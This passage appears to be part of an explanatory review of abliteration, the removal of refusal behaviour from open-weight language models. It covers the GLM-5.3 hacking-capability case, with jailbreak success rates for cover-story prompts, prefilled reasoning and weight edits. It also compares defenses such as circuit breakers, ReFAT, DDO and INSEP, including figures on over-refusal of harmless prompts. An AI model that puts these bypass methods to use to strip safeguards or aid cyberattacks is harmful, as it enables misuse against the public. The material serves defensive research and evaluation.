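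Getting past refusal can also make answers worse. Harmful answers are hard to grade, so some researchers trained models to refuse harmless topics and then used jailbreaks to get answers anyway. According to Young, the jailbreaks cut accuracy by up to 92%, but that is the worst case among several, and abliteration may reduce accuracy much less.

This is reassuring only about models that would do a harmful task badly even if they complied. Refusal may be the main obstacle to misusing a more capable model, so removing it matters more as open-weight models improve.

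### How easily refusals come off

Abliterating a typical open-weight model takes a few hundred prompts and one graphics processor. Young notes that many abliterated models are available on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, and that free tools automate the work. The developer of one such tool reported that the older, direction-based methods increasingly failed on newer models.

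To test whether newer models are harder to abliterate, Young applied the same editing effort to five pairs of older and newer releases from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral families. After direction-based editing, the newer model kept between 1 point less and 37 points more refusal than its predecessor. Only the increase in OLMo clearly exceeded the variation between repeated runs. In Gemma, the increase came entirely from one collection of malicious-code requests, and it reversed on public test sets. Newer models are therefore not reliably harder to abliterate, and an attacker who spent more effort than Young would probably remove more of their refusal.

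### The case of GLM-5.3

The Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026. It had trained the model specifically to find security flaws by having it practice in controlled environments, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks of safety work, then released them.

In September, Anthropic published its own tests of the model in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64–100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, keeps the weights of its own models private and has a commercial interest in showing that open weights are dangerous. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, makes this point and gives the rate for each technique, based on 50 trials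 in a simulated environment.

| Technique | What the attacker must control | Trials in which GLM-5.3 complied |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model that it is taking part in a security exercise | The prompt | 64% |
| Writing the start of the model's reasoning for it | The prompt and the start of the output | 92% |
| Abliteration | The weights | 100% |

The range of 64–100% therefore combines results from an ordinary jailbreak and a change to the weights. The cover story required no access to the model's internals, and an attacker can try it more than once. If attempts were independent, at least one of three would succeed about 95% of the time (1 − 0.36³). Abliteration works more consistently because it doesn't depend on a persuasive prompt. On a separate set of clearly harmful requests, it reduced refusals from over 90% to between 2% and 12%, with no drop in performance on science questions.

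The edit took Anthropic about 2,200 hours of processor time, which cost roughly $4,400. Vonk reports an estimate of $1,200 for an experienced team. Modified copies appeared online within days of the release. Running a copy still requires data-center hardware, which excludes most casual users but not a criminal group that can rent it.

Fasano and colleagues add that the same attacks failed against Claude, Anthropic's own model, with its safeguards on. Only the cover story attack can be compared directly, because customers can't edit Claude's weights or write the start of its reasoning. The contrast is mainly evidence that keeping weights private prevents some attacks altogether, and weaker evidence of which model had the better safety training.

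The risk from GLM-5.3's compliance depends on what the model can do. In Anthropic's tests, it built a complete attack on a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic withheld from general release in April because of its hacking ability. One researcher had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of human attention, and it produced a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

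The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has no commercial stake, gave a more restrained assessment. It called GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date" but placed it about four months behind the best US models. On ExploitBench, the test that produced the 50 and 56 successes, CAISI scored GLM-5.3 at 61.1% and the best US model at 100%. Vonk explains that CAISI took the best of three attempts and gave partial credit, whereas Anthropic counted only complete attacks. CAISI and Anthropic also compared GLM-5.3 with different US models, so their results can both be correct.

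Other tests also support a short lag. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the previous version, GLM-5.2, matched the hacking skills of a US model released in February. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also put GLM-5.2 about four months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models in 2025. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed only 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, but this was the firm's best result for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

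### The dispute over the practical risk

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argued in early October that the alarm was overdone. More than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Lambert saw this as a test of earlier warnings, including one that a model like Mythos in criminal hands would be "an actual disaster".

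The missing attributions are strong evidence that no sudden disaster has happened, because people would notice one whatever its cause, but they are weaker evidence against a rise in ordinary attacks. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026), a commentary on terrorist misuse of abliterated models, points out that a company hosting a model can see who uses it and for what. When attackers run a model on their own machines, the developer can't see this, and investigators may never learn which model the attackers used.

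Later that month, a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures and reported hacks led some people to talk of a "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stood by the earlier argument but admitted to being "nervous" about it and doubted that "fine" was the right word for what was coming. The disclosures don't settle whether the argument was right, since defenders also use AI to find flaws, and a published flaw is not evidence that anyone used an abliterated model. Lambert also stressed that a flaw is only one step in an attack. Epoch AI, a research organization, used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from Firefox users, but a criminal would still have to get people to visit it.

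Unrestricted models also have legitimate uses. Network defenders have to ask many of the same questions as attackers, and a cautious model may refuse both. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, accepts that attackers can strip the safety training from open-weight models, but argues that defenders gain more from wide access because they outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can fix software before releasing it. The argument is weakest for organizations that are slow to install patches, because an attacker needs to find only one unpatched flaw.

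Supporters of open models often cite an attack on Hugging Face. *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed* (Wei, 2026) credits a Chinese model with helping to stop it, and *When guardrails go wrong* cites the incident as a clear example of open models making cyber defense easier. The case supports giving defenders a capable model they can run themselves. It supports publishing abliterated versions less strongly, because those would help defenders only where the original model refuses their requests.

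According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai gave vetted security partners early access to GLM-5.3 during a two-week delay, then published the weights for everyone. The delay gave those partners time to find and repair flaws, but Z.ai can't recall the copies that people have since downloaded. OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organizations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

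## Defenses that try to preserve refusal, and how they were tested

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't filter requests or cut off access, so any defense must already be in the weights. Researchers have tried diverting the hidden states behind harmful answers, training models to refuse under simulated attack, and making the refusal direction harder to find. Several of these defenses did well in their inventors' tests but much worse in later ones.

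### Diverting harmful states

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, targeted the harmful answers that a model can still write once something gets past its refusals. Their circuit breakers are extra training that compares the new model with a frozen copy of the original and minimizes a weighted sum of two penalties, or losses:

rerouting loss = max(0, cos(h, h′)), on harmful text

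retain loss = ‖h − h′‖, on harmless text

Here h is the original model's hidden state and h′ is the new model's state for the same text. The rerouting loss reaches zero once the two states are at right angles, so training turns the states for harmful text away from their original directions. The retain loss is the distance between the two states, so training keeps the states for harmless text close to the originals. Suppose the original state is (3, 4) and the new one is (4, −3). On harmful text, the rerouting loss is zero because 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) = 0. On harmless text, the retain loss would be √50, or about 7.1.

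The harmful examples contained only answers, without the requests that led to them, because including the requests would tend to make Llama 3 refuse. The training would then miss the states it was meant to divert.

On Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers cut the success rate of an attack on hidden states from 91.2% to 8.7%. They also cut the success rate of an attack using soft prompts, which are optimized input vectors that don't correspond to any words, from 80.4% to 9.6%. The model's score on a conversation benchmark barely changed.

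*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) repeated the soft-prompt test with a stronger attack, which succeeded on 100% of requests against both models that Zou and colleagues had released and against three models without circuit breakers. So circuit breakers gave no measurable protection against this attack, and the original 9.6% was mainly due to a weak test. Schwinn and Geisler had doubted the low figure because, in other areas of machine learning, attackers who can feed in any numbers they like normally succeed every time. They also read samples of the answers and found that the automatic judge had wrongly marked one as harmful and three as safe, so the judge probably didn't inflate the result.

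The retest did not cover attacks on hidden states, which circuit breakers have resisted better. In *Decoy Direction Optimization*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) found that standard directional ablation succeeded only 1.1% of the time on Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers. But when the attacker kept estimating and removing new directions, the success rate reached 75%. The defense also transferred poorly to some other models. On Gemma 2 9B, standard ablation succeeded 65.0% of the time with circuit breakers and 66.5% without them. Muhamed and colleagues tried only a few training configurations per model, so more careful tuning might have helped.

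### Training under simulated attack

Latent adversarial training attacks the model during training. An optimizer looks for the change δ to the hidden states h that most favors a harmful answer, and the training then adjusts the weights θ so that the model refuses anyway. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, write the general goal as

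maximize over θ: the minimum over δ of safety(h + δ),

where δ has a limited size and the safety score compares how likely the model is to refuse and to comply. Searching for the worst δ at every step is expensive.

Yu and colleagues' own method, ReFAT, skips the search and uses directional ablation as the simulated attack. For each batch of training examples, it estimates the refusal direction from a random sample of prompts, ablates it while the model processes harmful requests, and trains the model to refuse them anyway. They expected this to help against jailbreak prompts too, because they had found that four types of jailbreak shifted hidden states against the refusal direction, and that restoring the usual component along it disabled all four.

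*HARC* found that PAIR, one of the four, left the refusal signal active. The two results may be compatible, because Yu and colleagues measured their direction at the end of the user's turn, where it may reflect harmfulness more than refusal.

DeepRefusal ablates the refusal direction at random during training, so the model learns to restore its refusal. Young reports that attack success fell by about 95% with DeepRefusal, and from 53% to 10% with ReFAT under ablation on Llama 3 8B. Both figures come from the papers that introduced the methods.

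Other defenses train open-weight models to resist harmful fine-tuning. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, point out that an attacker may not need fine-tuning if the model already has the harmful knowledge. On Llama 3.1 8B, abliteration succeeded on 79–98% of requests against these defenses and on 99% against the unprotected model.

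Abliteration-resistant tuning (ART) abliterates a copy of the model at each training step and adjusts the original so that the abliterated copy becomes worse at producing harmful answers. ART lowered the success rate of abliteration from 93% to 49% on Gemma 3 1B and from 99% to 65% on Llama 3.1 8B. The test was demanding because an attack counted as successful if any of many versions of the edit made the model answer the request. But ART made no difference to fine-tuning attacks on Llama, and the protected Gemma model refused 11% of harmless requests, up from none.

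### Spreading or hiding the signal

Extended-refusal training spreads the refusal signal over more tokens. According to Young, abliteration reduced refusals by at most 10% in models trained this way, compared with 70–80% in ordinary models. However, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *INSEP* that the method's developers tested it against only one attack and did not compare it with other defenses.

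Decoy Direction Optimization (DDO), which Muhamed and colleagues released in September 2026, leaves the refusal mechanism in place but distorts the attacker's estimate of it. It rewrites a few little-used units so that harmful requests also produce a large signal at right angles to the refusal direction. When an attacker subtracts the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones, the decoy dominates the difference, so ablation mostly removes the decoy. Random decoys gave little protection, leaving attack success on Llama 3 8B at 72.3%. Muhamed and colleagues had to optimize the decoys against a simulated ablation, which took about two minutes on one GPU.

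The table compares DDO with earlier defenses on Llama 3 8B. Its second column gives the share of harmless but harmful-sounding prompts that the model answered, so a low figure means high over-refusal.

| Defense | Harmless prompts answered | Attack success, standard ablation | Attack success, automated abliteration tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 85.1% | 88.7% |
| Circuit breakers | 95.6% | 1.1% | 24.0% |
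| Latent adversarial training | 20.8% | 6.8% | 82.3% |
| ReFAT | 60.4% | 4.4% | 85.3% |
| DDO | 91.6% | 1.8% | 18.0% |

All four defenses look strong against standard ablation, but the automated tool, which searches over many versions of the edit, almost completely undid latent adversarial training and ReFAT. Latent adversarial training also made the model refuse most of the harmless prompts, so its low attack success rate comes partly from refusing nearly everything.

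DDO did well in both tests and kept the success rate of standard ablation below 10% in all six model families that Muhamed and colleagues studied in detail. But when the attacker repeatedly estimated new directions, a version of DDO designed for this case still failed 65% of the time, and the best defense in that test failed 58% of the time. Muhamed and colleagues assume that the attacker has no copy of the model from before the defense. If the developer has already published one, the attacker can abliterate that instead.

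INSEP, from November 2026, tries to leave the attacker little to estimate. It measures how well the refusal direction separates harmful from harmless prompts. If p is the component of a prompt's hidden state along that direction, the separability is

d = (average p on harmful prompts − average p on harmless prompts)² ÷ (variance of p on harmful prompts + variance of p on harmless prompts).

If the averages are 6 and 2 and both variances are 1, then d = 4² ÷ 2 = 8. If training moves the averages to 3.5 and 3, d falls to 0.125. Shrinking all the hidden states equally doesn't lower d. Halving every value in the original example reduces the gap from 4 to 2 and each variance from 1 to 0.25, so d is still 8.

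Training lowers d on the prompts that are currently easiest to separate. Other penalties keep the model from changing which prompts it refuses and which it answers.

A model can still refuse when d is low, because later layers can use patterns that don't show up in the averages. Suppose harmful requests produce the states (2, 2) and (−2, −2) equally often, and harmless ones produce (2, −2) and (−2, 2) equally often. Both groups average (0, 0), so subtracting the averages gives no direction. A later layer could still trigger refusal whenever the two coordinates have the same sign.

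Brugere and colleagues tested the INSEP defense on Llama 3.2 1B by measuring how often the refusal direction ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one. INSEP reduced this from 99.7% to 48.8%, about the same as guessing, but a different direction still ranked the prompts correctly 99.9% of the time. Ablating that other direction barely raised compliance with harmful requests. It already separated the prompts at the model's first layer, so it probably reflects their wording rather than the decision to refuse.

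Lower separability seems to provide much of the protection. When Brugere and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B without the separability penalty, the average harm score after basic abliteration rose from 0.05 to 0.38, on a scale from 0 to 1.

### How the defenses compare

Brugere and colleagues tested seven defenses on eight models against five attacks. Four of the attacks were forms of abliteration, and the fifth supplied the start of the model's answer. The defenses were INSEP, several already described, Booster, which is meant to resist harmful fine-tuning, and AMRA, which disguises the refusal signal. The researchers excluded DeepRefusal and extended refusal, and they did not test DDO because it came out after they had run the tests.

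Harm scores alone would be misleading, because a broken model that writes nonsense looks safe. They therefore combined three quantities:

score = (1 − harm) × (worst of coherence, directness and 1 − over-refusal) × (share of MMLU accuracy kept)

Coherence is the share of answers that are well-formed, and directness is the share that address the question. The table shows averages over the models. Higher scores and lower harm are better.

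| Defense | Score, average over attacks | Score, worst attack | Harm, average over attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.799 | 0.741 | 0.083 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.563 | 0.323 | 0.308 |
| ART | 0.556 | 0.403 | 0.352 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.517 | 0.215 | 0.225 |
| Booster | 0.474 | 0.225 | 0.377 |
| No defense | 0.469 | 0.170 | 0.499 |
| ReFAT | 0.391 | 0.230 | 0.586 |
| AMRA | 0.378 | 0.326 | 0.162 |

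INSEP leads by a wide margin in every column. The order of the rest depends on the measure, and the gap between circuit breakers and ART in the first column is too small to matter. An attacker can pick whichever attack works best, so the second column better indicates the risk of releasing a model. The combined score is useful for cases like AMRA, which has the second-lowest harm but the lowest average score, partly because only 17% of its answers on Gemma 2 2B addressed the question.

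Brugere and colleagues trained ReFAT on eight models with its default settings, and on average it did worse than no defense. Muhamed and colleagues had tested a ready-made ReFAT version of a different model, Llama 3 8B, and found that it cut the success rate of standard ablation to 4.4%. They also saw ReFAT fail on other models, including Mistral 7B, where ablation succeeded 57.6% of the time. ReFAT's effectiveness evidently depends heavily on the model and on how carefully it is tuned.

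INSEP ranked first among the defenses, but its developers ran the comparison. They ran a large tuning search for four of the competing defenses on Qwen2.5 7B, and the best of these scored 0.763, compared with 0.864 for INSEP with default settings. However, the attacks estimated their directions from largely the same prompt collections used to train INSEP. INSEP still resisted the attacks in a small check with unrelated prompts.

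On Llama 3.2 1B, a wider search for directions raised INSEP's worst-case harm from 0.15 in the main tests to 0.33, though a version trained for this attack kept it to 0.13. INSEP has also not been tested against the repeated re-estimation that broke the strongest defenses in Muhamed and colleagues' tests. The largest model in the comparison had 14 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the much larger open-weight models that pose the greatest risk.

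The ranking also leaves out harmful fine-tuning. Brugere and colleagues tested fine-tuning only on Llama 3.2 1B, where a short run raised harm to 0.72 with INSEP and 0.73 with no defense. None of the other defenses helped much either. An attacker who has the resources to fine-tune may therefore get past all of them.

### What a tampering test can prove

Evaluators can also use attacks on weights and hidden states to test how dangerous a model could become. According to Brugere and colleagues, Che and colleagues argue in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that such attacks give conservative estimates of a model's worst-case capability. An evaluator who tests only the released model learns what it does while its refusals work, but learns little about what it could do without them.

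If an abliterated model gives a correct, detailed answer to a harmful request, the original model must already have had the ability, because abliteration adds no knowledge. Success after fine-tuning is weaker evidence, since the training examples may have supplied some of the knowledge. A failed attack is much less informative, because the model may lack the ability, the defense may work, or the attacker may have given up too early, as in the first soft-prompt test of circuit breakers. An attack can also damage the model so badly that it can no longer give answers it could have given before.

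Counting refusals by keyword adds another source of error. Brugere and colleagues compared a search for stock refusal phrases with a language-model judge on an ART-trained model's answers to 500 harmful prompts. The keyword search found 8 refusals and the judge found 186. Most of the difference came from evasive replies such as "I'm not sure what you're asking me to do", which contain no stock refusal phrase but don't help the attacker. However, in the same test on an INSEP-trained model, the judge mislabeled 37 harmful answers as refusals, including instructions for stealing a neighbor's Christmas decorations.

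Young compared older and newer releases and found that the newer ones were not uniformly harder to attack. Different attack methods sometimes led to opposite conclusions about whether a newer model was harder to attack than its predecessor. With a method that doesn't rely on a refusal direction, the newer Qwen model kept 34 percentage points more refusal than its predecessor, while the newer Gemma model kept 26 points less. Neither figure is precise, because Young ran this method only once per model and repeated runs on smaller models varied considerably.

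A model that refuses more harmful prompts isn't necessarily harder to abliterate. Before any edit, the newer Mistral model's refusal rate on harmful prompts was 18 percentage points higher than its predecessor's. After abliteration, the two refused about equally often.

Young's results also understate what attackers can do. Young tested eight abliterated models shared by other people, and four refused less often than Young's best edit of the same original model. For Qwen3.8 27B, the shared version refused 1.4% of harmful prompts and Young's best version refused 14.0%.
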